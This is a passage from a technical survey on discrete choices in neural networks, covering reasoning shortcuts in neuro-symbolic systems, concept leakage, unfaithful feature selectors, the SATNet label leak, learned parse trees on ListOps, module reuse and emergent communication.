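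In the errors they did explain, from the histogram and ranking programs, the discrete part had counted correctly. The mistake arose in the final scoring step, whose real-valued weights Transformer Programs never harden.

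## Do the learned symbols mean what their labels say?

The histogram and sorting programs received symbols as input, so the token "4" meant 4 by definition. A network that works from photographs has to assign its own symbols, and its training may not determine what each symbol stands for.

### Four sums and six readings

Suppose a network reads one digit image at a time and learns only from sums, as in DeepProbLog's addition test. For each image, it makes a hard choice among the ten digits. Training covers four pairs of images: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The network must read 0 and 1 correctly to get the first two sums right. But its readings of 2 and 3 only have to add up to 5, and its readings of 2 and 4 to 6, so six different sets of readings fit the training data.

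| Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Reads 4 as | Answer to 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A network that reads 2, 3 and 4 as 4, 1 and 2 gets all four training sums right, since it reads 2 + 3 as 4 + 1 and 2 + 4 as 4 + 2. But it reads 3 + 4 as 1 + 2 and answers 3. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define a reasoning shortcut as a solution like this one, which fits the training data as well as any solution can but whose symbols don't match the true ones.

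Checking the hardened program would not expose the error, because every choice is already one-hot, so hardening changes nothing, and the program adds correctly. Renaming the symbols wouldn't help either, because every wrong row uses one symbol for two different digits. In the 4, 1, 2 row, for example, images of 1 and 3 are both classified as 1. More images of the same four pairs would make no difference, but a single example of 3 + 4 = 7 would rule out all five wrong rows.

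The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more dangerous case. A driving system must stop for pedestrians and red lights. If its network labels pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time, but its explanation, that the light is red, is false. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops when the "pedestrian" symbol is on would still be valid, but it would not cover the people whom the network labels as red lights.

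The same mismatch can occur in systems that use Gumbel-softmax. In *An Interpretable Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Framework for Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use it to choose the form of a database query and the relation in it, such as "located in". They present the resulting chain of steps as a transparent account of why the system made a recommendation, such as a particular hotel. But they train the system on raw dialogues with no labels for the steps, so training doesn't directly require the chosen relation to be the one the user asked about.

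### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues' 2023 paper gives a formula for the number of hard readings that fit the training data perfectly:

N = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data]

Here g is a combination of true symbols, such as (2, 3), α is one possible reading of the symbols, and β is the rule, in this case addition. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One of the N readings is correct, so the other N − 1 are shortcuts. In the example, N is 6.

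The count depends on which readings the architecture allows. For example, the "exclusive or" of two bits is 0 for two of the four possible pairs and 1 for the other two. A network that reads both images together can turn each pair into either of the two pairs with the same answer, so N = 2⁴ = 16. A network that reads each image separately, with the same weights, can only read both bits correctly or swap 0 and 1 everywhere, so N = 2. This swap is the shortcut that 11 of van Krieken and colleagues' 20 networks learned.

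Addition has no such shortcut if the training data cover every pair of digits and the network reads each image separately. Pairs of identical digits rule it out, because a network that reads both images as the same digit can get 3 + 3 = 6 right only by reading them as 3. Equal bits don't help in this way with "exclusive or", because the result is 0 whether both bits are 0 or both are 1.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a tool that counts shortcuts before anyone trains a network. With complete data on three bits, it finds 6 solutions for "and" and 24 for "exclusive or", including the correct reading in each case. The 6 are the orders in which a network can assign three symbols to three images. "Exclusive or" also allows any even number of flipped bits, which multiplies the count by four. With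 only one training example, the count for "exclusive or" rises to 192.

Counting hard readings is enough because exact and fuzzy logic agree when every symbol is one-hot, so a one-hot shortcut in one system is a shortcut in all of them. The 2025 overview also shows that, in systems such as DeepProbLog, a perfectly trained network has no soft shortcuts if the task has no one-hot ones. This theorem assumes that each image determines its symbols and that the symbols determine the answer.

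*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. A task is safe only if swapping two symbols never turns one valid reading into another. This condition is not sufficient, because in the addition example no such swap connects any two of the six rows, yet five of them are wrong.

### What networks learn and what the remedies cost

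Complete data did not prevent shortcuts in experiments. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks to compute "exclusive or" on every combination of three bits, and to add every pair of digits, until each method had produced 30 nearly perfect models. All the "exclusive or" models had learned a shortcut, as had between 83% and 100% of the addition models, depending on the method. No model learned a shortcut when the architecture made each symbol depend only on its own part of the input. Shortcuts are easier to avoid with three bits than with two, because swapping 0 and 1 everywhere reverses the "exclusive or" of three bits.

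In the next test, the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with both digits even and eight with both odd, and reading the images separately was no longer enough. Marconato and colleagues tried making the network redraw each image from its symbol and style, rewarding it for using all ten digits about equally often, and labelling some of the digits. The table gives F1 scores in percent for two of the methods.

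| Remedy | DeepProbLog: sums | DeepProbLog: digits | Logic Tensor Networks: sums | Logic Tensor Networks: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Redrawing | 79.8 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Variety | 98.1 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Variety and labels | 91.9 | 88.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

Guessing would give a digit score of about 10%, so a score of 0.1% means the networks consistently misread the digits. No single remedy solved the problem, but combinations worked well for these two methods. With the semantic loss, where a separate neural layer predicts the sum, the digit score never exceeded 61.5%. The variety reward works like the batch term that prevents collapse and has the same drawback.

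Training on several tasks was more effective. In the first example, 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8 would together rule out all five wrong rows. In a similar test with a few pairs of digits, DeepProbLog's digit score was 0% when trained only on sums, 37.6% when trained only on products and 99.8% when trained on both. But someone has to supply the second set of answers, and many applications have no suitable second task.

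In a test on real dashcam images, DeepProbLog had to infer 21 concepts, such as "red light", and derive the permitted actions from them. Without concept labels, it scored 71.4% on actions and 39.4% on concepts. With them, the concept score rose to 60.5%, but the action score fell to 68.2%. A network that used concept labels and a learned linear layer instead of exact rules scored 70.8% on actions and 62.1% on concepts, so the exact rules did not improve accuracy.

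*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that redrawing and entropy terms fail on the harder tasks in Bortolotti and colleagues' benchmark. It proposes grounding symbols in prototypes, or typical examples. It shows that this greatly reduces the number of one-hot shortcuts if images of the same concept form clusters in the network's internal space. That condition is plausible for handwritten digits but harder to guarantee for street scenes, where one image contains many objects.

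Bortolotti and colleagues also generated synthetic traffic scenes, trained five systems on ordinary traffic rules, and then tested them on the ambulance rules. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts, then uses a learned layer to compute the answer from them. CLIP is an image model already trained on a large collection of captioned pictures.

| System | Actions | Concepts | Actions under the new rules |
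|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

These are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. Every system got worse, but the concept score did not predict by how much. The concept bottleneck model, which had labels for some concepts, got the highest concept score but the lowest final score, while CLIP had the lowest concept score and lost the least. The concept scores for CLIP and the ordinary network come from a probe applied after training, which can add noise, so they are not fully comparable with the others. Still, how well a system copes with new conditions clearly depends on more than correct symbols.

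### A selection that gives away the answer

L2X, a method from 2018, uses Gumbel-softmax to explain a classification by selecting the parts of the input that matter most. It trains two networks together. A selector receives the whole input and picks up to k features, such as pixels, by drawing k Gumbel-softmax samples. A predictor receives only the selected features, with the others set to zero, and predicts the class. If the predictor succeeds, the selected features seem to contain the evidence for the class.

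Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. On handwritten digits, L2X's predictor was right 96.0% of the time when it received a single pixel out of 784, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image. A single pixel can't show which digit an image contains, but the selector received the whole image, so it could identify the digit itself and pick a pixel to stand for it, for example one position for every 3 and another for every 8. The predictor only had to learn which digit each position stood for.

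They prove that such codes can be optimal. If the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the selector is penalized for each feature it uses, then the best solution selects at most one feature per input. Images of the ten digits have 784 pixels, far more than such a code requires.

To detect these codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden. EVAL-X therefore learns how visible pixels relate to digits without learning the selector's code. Their proposed fix, REAL-X, trains the predictor in the same way and adapts only the selector to it.

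| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The 11.4% for L2X is close to chance. The figure is rough, because the evaluator is trained with about 392 pixels visible at a time and almost never just one, but no fair evaluator could get near 96% from one pixel. INVASE and BASE-X make hard yes-or-no selections rather than L2X's soft ones, and their accuracy also dropped sharply, so the softness of Gumbel-softmax cannot be the main cause.

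The pattern was the same on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. L2X scored 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% with the evaluator. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and L2X came last with 3.57.

A selector can also leave out a feature that it relied on. In synthetic data where one number decided which of two formulas applied, L2X selected that number in only 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always selected it. The L2X selector could use the number without selecting it, and indicate the right formula through its choice of other features. Similarly, if a blood test decides whether a doctor should look at a heart scan or a chest X-ray, an explanation could show the scan but omit the test.

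The same problem occurs in systems that select a few words from a text to justify a label, which Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) studied in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. They note that a selector could pick the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor would then always be right, even though the selected words would explain nothing. In a real example, one system selected a full stop, "looks" and two instances of "no" to justify a negative rating of a beer's appearance, and omitted "pretty gross". These systems made hard selections, and Yu and colleagues trained them with REINFORCE.

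Their remedy adds a second predictor that sees only the unselected words. The selector gets a higher reward when this predictor fails, so it has to remove the real evidence from the remaining text. The remedy matters most when the selector predicts the label before choosing words, because it can then easily encode its prediction in its choice. On reviews about a beer's appearance, the main predictor's accuracy fell slightly, from 87.0% to 85.3%, while accuracy from the unselected words fell from 85.8% to 73.6%. The remedy only partly worked, since accuracy from the unselected words would have fallen to about 50% if the selected words had contained all the evidence.

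### Leakage through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, people usually label the concepts, which removes many reasoning shortcuts. But a concept's score can give the right answer and still carry additional information, which is called leakage. Suppose a network gives "has wings" a score of 0.91 for every sparrow and 0.93 for every crow. Both scores mean yes, but the next layer can use the difference to tell the species apart.

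*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ the network's version of it, Y the label, and I the mutual information. A concept can also leak information about other concepts, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats as a separate type.

Rounding each concept to yes or no blocks the most obvious route for leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial datasets whose concepts were unrelated to the label. With soft concepts, the model still classified most examples correctly, which was possible only through leakage. Accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance, when the concepts were rounded.

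Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts remove leakage completely. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* argues that they do by definition, as long as the concept predictor's outputs are rounded and it trains without access to the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may occur in any form of concept, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) holds that irrelevant hard concepts can pass on unintended information.

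Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that soft concepts give about the label beyond what the hard ones give, so hard concepts have none by construction. The formula above instead compares the network's concept with the true one, so a hard concept can leak. Suppose the true concept is a coin toss, but the network outputs the class label instead. The output is a single hard bit, but all the information in it is leakage. Training the concept predictor separately removes the incentive to do this, but the predictor's mistakes can still correlate with the label, for example if it overlooks wings mainly on one species.

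Preventing leakage usually reduces accuracy. "Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models" notes that hard models tend to perform worse, and "In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models" points out that restricting some models to their concepts can make their predictions much worse. If there are too few concepts to determine the label, the network can't be both accurate and free of leakage. "Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models" therefore suggests using leakage as a diagnostic, since a model that does much better with soft concepts may have the wrong list of concepts.

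### SATNet and the leaked digits

SATNet, published in 2019, seemed to show that a network could learn symbols and rules together. It is a network layer that learns logical constraints on true-or-false variables and looks for values that satisfy as many of the constraints as possible. It relaxes the variables to continuous ones so that the layer is differentiable. In visual Sudoku, the input is 81 images of handwritten digits, with a 0 for each empty cell, and the network has to complete the grid without being given the rules. The original paper reported that SATNet solved 63.2% of new puzzles after training on 9,000.

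Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that the training code had accidentally supplied the labels of the input digits. The loss compared all 81 cells with the solution, including those already filled in. SATNet copies the filled-in cells unchanged, so for each of them the loss compared the network's prediction for an image with the correct digit, which is how an ordinary digit classifier is trained.

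When Chang and colleagues excluded the filled-in cells from the loss, SATNet solved 0% of the visual puzzles, in both training and testing. The change made no difference when the input was symbols, and SATNet still solved 97.6% of those puzzles. So it could learn the rules of Sudoku but not what the images stood for. Even with the leaked labels, eight of ten training runs on images failed completely. In the two that succeeded, the network learned to read digits before it began to solve puzzles.

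Chang and colleagues also designed a much easier test, in which a network turns an image of a digit into one of ten internal symbols and SATNet matches each symbol to an output. Some configurations did no better than chance, while a carefully tuned one reached 99%. But even a perfect score would not show that internal symbol 3 stands for the digit 3, because the matching is also learned, and any of the 10! (about 3.6 million) ways of assigning symbols to digits works equally well. Renaming the symbols would fix such a mix-up, since each digit still has its own symbol.

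Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, later repaired the system without using digit labels. They first used self-supervised learning to train the image-reading network on the images alone, and SATNet then reached full accuracy without the label leak. An added proofreading step improved its results further. Gradients passing through the logical layer had not been enough to ground the symbols, but the repair shows that the original failure was not inherent in SATNet.

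### Whether hard choices help

Hard choices remove the information carried by small differences between scores, which helps in concept bottleneck models. They do not correct the wrong rows in the addition example, because those rows are all already one-hot.

Hard choices can even make a shortcut harder to notice. When the training data allow several readings, an entropy penalty pushes the network toward just one. The 2025 overview describes methods that expose the ambiguity, such as training several networks and comparing their symbols. In the addition example, the networks would all give the same symbols for 0 and 1, but if they had learned different rows, their symbols for 2, 3 and 4 would differ. A user would then know which symbols to label.

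Takemura and Inoue's *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) offers the best evidence that a more discrete design can help. Their method ties each network output to exactly one logical statement, and they report far fewer shortcuts on variants of the handwritten-digit tasks than with earlier methods based on soft probabilities. But the method also encodes the rules and constraints in a new way, and tying outputs to statements restricts the architecture as much as it imposes a hard choice. The improvement may therefore have the same source as the gain from reading each image separately, which also worked by reducing the number of wrong readings available to the network.

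## Compositional generalisation in learned trees, modules and invented languages

A program can have working rules and accurate labels and still fail on every combination absent from its training data. Hard choices might help, because a part that always does the same thing should be easier to reuse than a blend of parts. Researchers first tested this idea on a large scale between about 2017 and 2024, using networks that chose which words to group, which weights to use or which symbols to send.

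### Learning which words to merge

Linguists describe a sentence as a tree in which words join into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. Choi, Yoo and Lee (2017), in *Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures*, let a network choose this tree itself. For the words "the cat sat on", it works as follows:

1. The network computes a vector for each pair of neighbours: "the cat", "cat sat" and "sat on".
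2. It scores each vector by its similarity to a learned reference vector.
3. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax picks one pair, for example "the cat".
4. The vector for "the cat" replaces the two words, and the network repeats the process with "the cat", "sat" and "on".

A sentence of 20 words has about 1.8 billion possible trees of this kind, but the network builds one in only 19 merges. After training, the network drops the noise and always merges the pair with the highest score.

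The network learns only from a task such as SNLI, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it is never shown a correct tree. Choi and colleagues' small version got 82.6% right after about 40 minutes of training. An earlier network that learned its trees with REINFORCE got 80.5% and reportedly took three to four days. The new method also beat networks that used trees from a conventional parser, so Choi and colleagues suggested that ordinary syntax may not be the best structure for every task.

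If the network had found a better grammar, separate training runs should have found roughly the same one. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) checked this in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, using SNLI and a harder dataset, MultiNLI. In the table, F1 measures how many phrases two trees share, and 100 means they are identical. The last column compares the trees with the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences that linguists parsed by hand.

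| Source of the trees | Accuracy on MultiNLI | F1 between runs | F1 with the Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 69.5% | 49.9 | 19.0 |
| Network trained to imitate a parser | 68.1% | 73.2 | 54.3 |
| Random merges | 68.0% | 32.6 | 21.3 |
| No tree (ordinary recurrent network) | 69.1% | – | – |

The learned trees had the best accuracy, but they matched the linguists' trees no better than random trees did. In 77% of sentences the network merged the first two words, which produced phrases such as "Kings frequently". More sensibly, it joined a negation to the next word in about 67% of cases, compared with 34% in random trees.

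This may be because the task did little to reward good trees, since random trees gave almost the same accuracy as a parser's. A fair test of the method needed a task that a network can't solve without the right tree.

### A task with one right tree

*ListOps* (Nangia and Bowman, 2018) introduced a task built from nested lists of digits. For example, [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0] equals 9, because the inner list gives 4 and the largest of 2, 9, 4 and 0 is 9. The network has to learn both what the operations mean and the order in which to apply them. A network that reads from left to right has to remember every list that is still open, whereas one that follows the correct tree only needs to handle one list at a time.

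A small network given the correct trees got 98.7% right. An ordinary recurrent network got 74.4%, and the best network with Gumbel-softmax trees got only 61.0%. The Gumbel-softmax trees varied so much between runs that they matched each other little better than random trees would (an F1 of 32.3 against 30.1). Their average F1 against the correct trees was 44.5, only slightly above the 41.6 that always merging from the left would have scored.

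Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin (2019), in *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics*, showed that the training was at fault. They kept the merging procedure but gave the parser its own weights, separate from those that compute the meaning of a phrase, and trained it with REINFORCE. To reduce noise, they compared the loss for each sampled tree with the loss for the tree the parser currently scores highest on the same input. They also used PPO, which allows several updates from the same samples while limiting how far each can change the parser.

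| Training of the parser | Average accuracy on ListOps |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 66.2% |
| With the comparison | 64.0% |
| With PPO | 66.5% |
| With both | 99.2% |
| With both, but shared weights | 64.7% |

Havrylov and colleagues suspected that the biased gradient of Gumbel-softmax was part of the problem, but REINFORCE, whose gradient is unbiased, did little better on its own. The parser also has to learn as fast as the rest of the network, which otherwise adapts to bad trees before the parser finds good ones. Their full method, trained on lists of up to 130 tokens, lost little accuracy on lists of up to 1,000. On ordinary sentences, it produced trivial trees, most of them close to balanced, so a parser that can learn the right structure still needs a task that rewards that structure.

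Later methods did well on long lists without reinforcement learning. *Ordered Memory* (2019) reports that its recurrent network with a special memory solved 99.9% of the standard test and recovered the correct trees perfectly. In *Beam Tree Recursive Cells*, Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) replaced the single Gumbel-softmax choice with beam search, which keeps the five best partial trees at each step so one bad merge is not final. In a second version, the fifth place holds a soft blend of all lower-ranked trees, so they also receive a gradient. They trained on lists of up to 100 tokens with at most five items per operation.

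| Model | 900–1,000 tokens | 10 items per operation | 15 items per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax trees | 37.9% | 51.4% | 50.5% |
| Beam search | 86.7% | 77.1% | 63.7% |
| Beam search with one soft place | 97.2% | 76.1% | 67.9% |
| Continuous tree-building | 98.0% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| Ordered Memory | 76.9% | 84.2% | 75.1% |
| Correct trees supplied | 100% | 80.5% | 79.0% |

Adding a blend improved the result on long lists, and a network that builds its trees by a continuous relaxation did as well as any other network that had to find its own trees. Hard merges were therefore not the source of length generalisation. Even networks with perfect trees did not solve the problems in the other two columns. A network can apply MAX to five items in the right order without having learned an operation that works for fifteen.

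Two studies from 2026 suggest that learned trees remain fragile. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) trained several networks on ListOps lists of at most 40 tokens and three levels of nesting, and all lost accuracy on longer lists. On lists with five levels, no network averaged more than 53.1% accuracy, and the best one merges along a balanced tree whatever the list contains. A respectable ListOps score is therefore weak evidence that a network has found the right structure.

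Kemal and Lieck (2026), in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, asked whether grammar can emerge from compression alone. Their network compresses a short sentence into one vector and tries to rebuild the sentence from it. It scores every possible tree, then uses straight-through Gumbel-softmax to choose how to form each phrase. The sentences come from an artificial grammar with 19 words, so a computer can check whether a tree is valid.

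Networks trained with identical data and settings but different random seeds produced valid trees for anywhere from 1% to 100% of new sentences. Always branching to the right would give 42%. Kemal and Lieck trained 24 networks, kept the eight that agreed most with the others, combined their trees by voting on each phrase, and trained a new network on the results. Over seven repetitions, this raised validity to 93% on average, without using any trees known to be correct.

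They also varied how hard the merges were. Hard merges helped a little, but much less than combining many runs. The median single network produced 55% valid trees with straight-through choices and 44% with soft blends. After the vote and retraining, the figures were 99% and 95%.

### Several discrete steps in a row

Each merge is one discrete step in a chain, and the training signal can fade along the chain. *Efficient Learning of Discrete-Continuous Computation Graphs*, by David Friede and Mathias Niepert, studies such chains. At a temperature of 1, the slope of an option's weight with respect to its own logit is at most 0.25. Four steps can therefore shrink the signal to 1/256 of its size, unless the layers between them amplify it.

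A second problem affects options that the network has stopped using. Friede and Niepert prove that

|∂L/∂θ_j| ≤ (√2/τ) · ‖∂L/∂z‖ · z_j

where θ_j is the logit of option j, z_j its weight in the sample, and ‖∂L/∂z‖ the overall size of the loss's slopes with respect to the weights. If z_j is close to zero, the logit gets almost no gradient, even if option j is the right one. When they trained a network to add handwritten digits, it sometimes assigned two different digits to the same option and left another unused. Accuracy then stayed on a plateau until the network began to use the missing option.

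Their first remedy, larger Gumbel noise, gives neglected options more chances. The scale of the noise starts at zero and rises towards the temperature:

β = τ(1 − exp(−γt))

where t is the training step and γ sets the speed. The second remedy is a temporary shortcut around each discrete step. Early in training, the step usually adds its continuous input to its output, so the gradient can bypass the choice. The network drops this shortcut more and more often, until all information has to pass through the discrete choices.

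On a version of ListOps with lists up to five levels deep, the network reached 96.1% accuracy with both the rising noise and the shortcuts, 95.1% with only the shortcuts, 74.8% with only the rising noise and 56.2% with neither. Friede and Niepert then tested it on deeper lists. The discrete network turns each intermediate result into one of the ten digits, while the continuous one passes on an unrestricted vector.

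| Network | 8 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | 83.7% | 76.9% |
| Learned trees, continuous results | 84.3% | 75.4% |
| Learned trees, discrete results | 92.7% | 88.7% |
| Correct trees, continuous results | 86.4% | 71.0% |
| Correct trees, discrete results | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The last two rows are good evidence that discrete results can improve generalisation, because both networks had the same trees. A slightly wrong vector can drift further at each level, whereas rounding it to a digit removes small errors. However, the designers also built in the fact that every intermediate result is a digit, and the discrete network used the same classifier for these results as for the final answer. It did not have to learn its own symbols, or learn that the output of one operation can be the input to another.

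A second benchmark consists of questions that require following several links in a database, such as where a book's author was born. The discrete network picks one database entry after each link. Friede and Niepert compared it with CoKE, a Transformer, by how often the right answer ranked in the top ten. These revised figures replace their earlier results, which came from a flawed evaluation.

| Database and training data | CoKE | Discrete network |
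|---|---|---|
| WordNet, all path lengths | 67.9% | 64.3% |
| WordNet, single links only | 16.7% | 52.2% |
| Freebase, all path lengths | 77.7% | 68.7% |
| Freebase, single links only | 37.3% | 63.9% |

CoKE did better when the training data included long paths, but the discrete network did far better when the models had to build long paths from single links. The models differ in more than their discrete steps, so this test is less conclusive than the ListOps one.

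Papazov and colleagues' networks added very long numbers without a softmax over their states, but their training data included every intermediate step, whereas Friede and Niepert's training data gave only final answers. Discrete results may therefore help most when the training data leave out the intermediate steps.

### Do networks reuse their weights?

Recombination would be easier if a network had one set of weights for each function and reused it wherever that function was needed. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used Gumbel-softmax to look for such sets in ordinary networks. They froze a trained network and gave each weight a yes-or-no gate, which they trained with the two-option, straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax. A pruning penalty closed every gate that a chosen subtask didn't need, and the remaining weights were the module for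 that subtask.

In one experiment, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. It could use the same adder for both sums. The table shows the results for a recurrent network.

| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for a + b | 2% | 100% |

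The network had learned addition twice, with separate weights each time. Another network, which had to add or multiply the same inputs, used partly separate weights for the two operations. The networks therefore developed specialised weights but did not reuse them. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard because the network would have to bring different inputs to the same place in the same format, and ordinary weights have to move and transform data at the same time.

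In a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently, the network could have learned each new task by relearning only its first layer. Instead, it used new weights for each task and began to share weights only when it ran out of free ones. The later layers shared much more when Csordás and colleagues gave gates on weights already in use an 88% chance of starting open, compared with 27% for unused weights.

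They also trained networks on all the commands in SCAN, then searched for the weights needed for the training half of the "jump" split. The resulting module did badly on the withheld commands, and had lost almost half the weights leading to the output JUMP. This suggests that the full network had weights for particular combinations instead of one general rule. But training a mask is a search for a small solution, so the module may not work the same way as the full network.

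Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their networks had to find the odd one out among four images. In one task, the other three images showed one shape inside another and touching it. In many networks, a mask could isolate the weights for "inside" from those for "touching", and removing one set of weights left the other function largely intact. Language models showed this separation more consistently after pretraining. These findings are compatible with Csordás and colleagues' main negative result, which was about reusing the same weights, because Lepori and colleagues tested whether different functions have separate weights.

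### Routing between built-in modules

Designers can also build the modules in and let the network learn which to use. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tested this on artificial data in which a known rule produced each answer, using networks with as many modules as there were rules. Networks that learned which module to use did only slightly better than a single large network. Training did not reliably give each rule its own module, and some modules went unused while others covered two rules. Assigning each rule to its own module by hand improved performance considerably when there were many rules, but not much when there were few.

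Large language models now use routing on a much bigger scale. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, 2026) argue that tokens share experts simply because their internal vectors are similar. When different models answered the same question, their experts overlapped by about 60%, no more than when the questions were entirely different. *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that the features most closely tied to one expert often belong to unrelated concepts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites earlier work in which routing matched human subject areas only weakly.

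Experts may specialise in operations instead of subjects. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts in the deep layers of one model perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in mathematical typesetting, on text about any topic. Such an expert is closer to a reusable function than an expert on biology would be.

Routing does follow human categories when the task makes them useful. In the image classifiers of *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026), most experts handled mainly one or two classes, both with soft routing and with a hard selection of two experts, so the hard choice was not the cause. Designers can also train for specialisation directly. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) adds a loss that rewards sending each task to its own expert. This made the match between tasks and experts much clearer, while accuracy stayed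 about the same. Specialisation may make a network easier to understand, but on this evidence it does little for performance on familiar tasks.

### Languages that networks invent

In a communication game, one network (the sender) sees an object and describes it in discrete symbols, and another (the receiver) uses the message to identify the object or do something with it. Gumbel-softmax suits this game because it can carry the receiver's gradient back through the symbols to the sender. In 2017, Serhii Havrylov and Ivan Titov used the straight-through version to train networks that described photographs to each other in sequences of symbols. That year, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel also used Gumbel-softmax, for agents that told each other where to go in a simple simulated world. They rewarded the agents for reusing common symbols, which kept the vocabulary small.

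In a compositional language, the sender might use one symbol for colour and another for shape, which lets it describe a blue circle after seeing only blue squares and red circles. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) found no correlation between how compositional a language was and how well the networks used it to describe new combinations, although one would expect compositional languages to generalise better. When the number of possible inputs was large enough, the networks learned to describe new combinations whether or not their language was compositional.

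A language can be systematic without having a separate symbol for each property. To communicate the position x = 3, y = 1, a compositional language would use "3, 1", but another language might use the sum and difference, "4, 2". Neither symbol on its own stands for x or y, so the second language scores low for compositionality, yet its rule covers every position, including new ones. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) tested hand-made languages that mix coordinates in a similar way. Depending on the task, they could match or outperform a compositional language in both ease of learning and generalisation.

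*Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) challenges the broader conclusion that compositionality is unimportant, while acknowledging that several studies found good generalisation without it. In Chaabouni and colleagues' own experiments, new networks learned the more compositional languages more easily, even when their architecture differed from the original pair's. A language that has to pass from learner to learner is more likely to survive if it is compositional, although two networks that only talk to each other don't need it to be.

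## Compositional generalisation in learned programs and differentiable logic

In the ListOps experiments, discrete steps helped most when the designers had already decided what each step could output. Building a network that also learns the steps themselves is harder. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network, the Neural Language Interpreter. It learns its own small programming language and uses Gumbel-softmax both to write programs in that language and to run them.

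### A network that invents its own instructions

The network has to infer a rule from examples. If 8 2 5 9 becomes 2 5 9 8, and 4 6 7 1 becomes 6 7 1 4, the rule is to shift the list one place to the left, with the first number moving to the end. The network then applies the rule to a new list. It never sees the rule written down, even in training.

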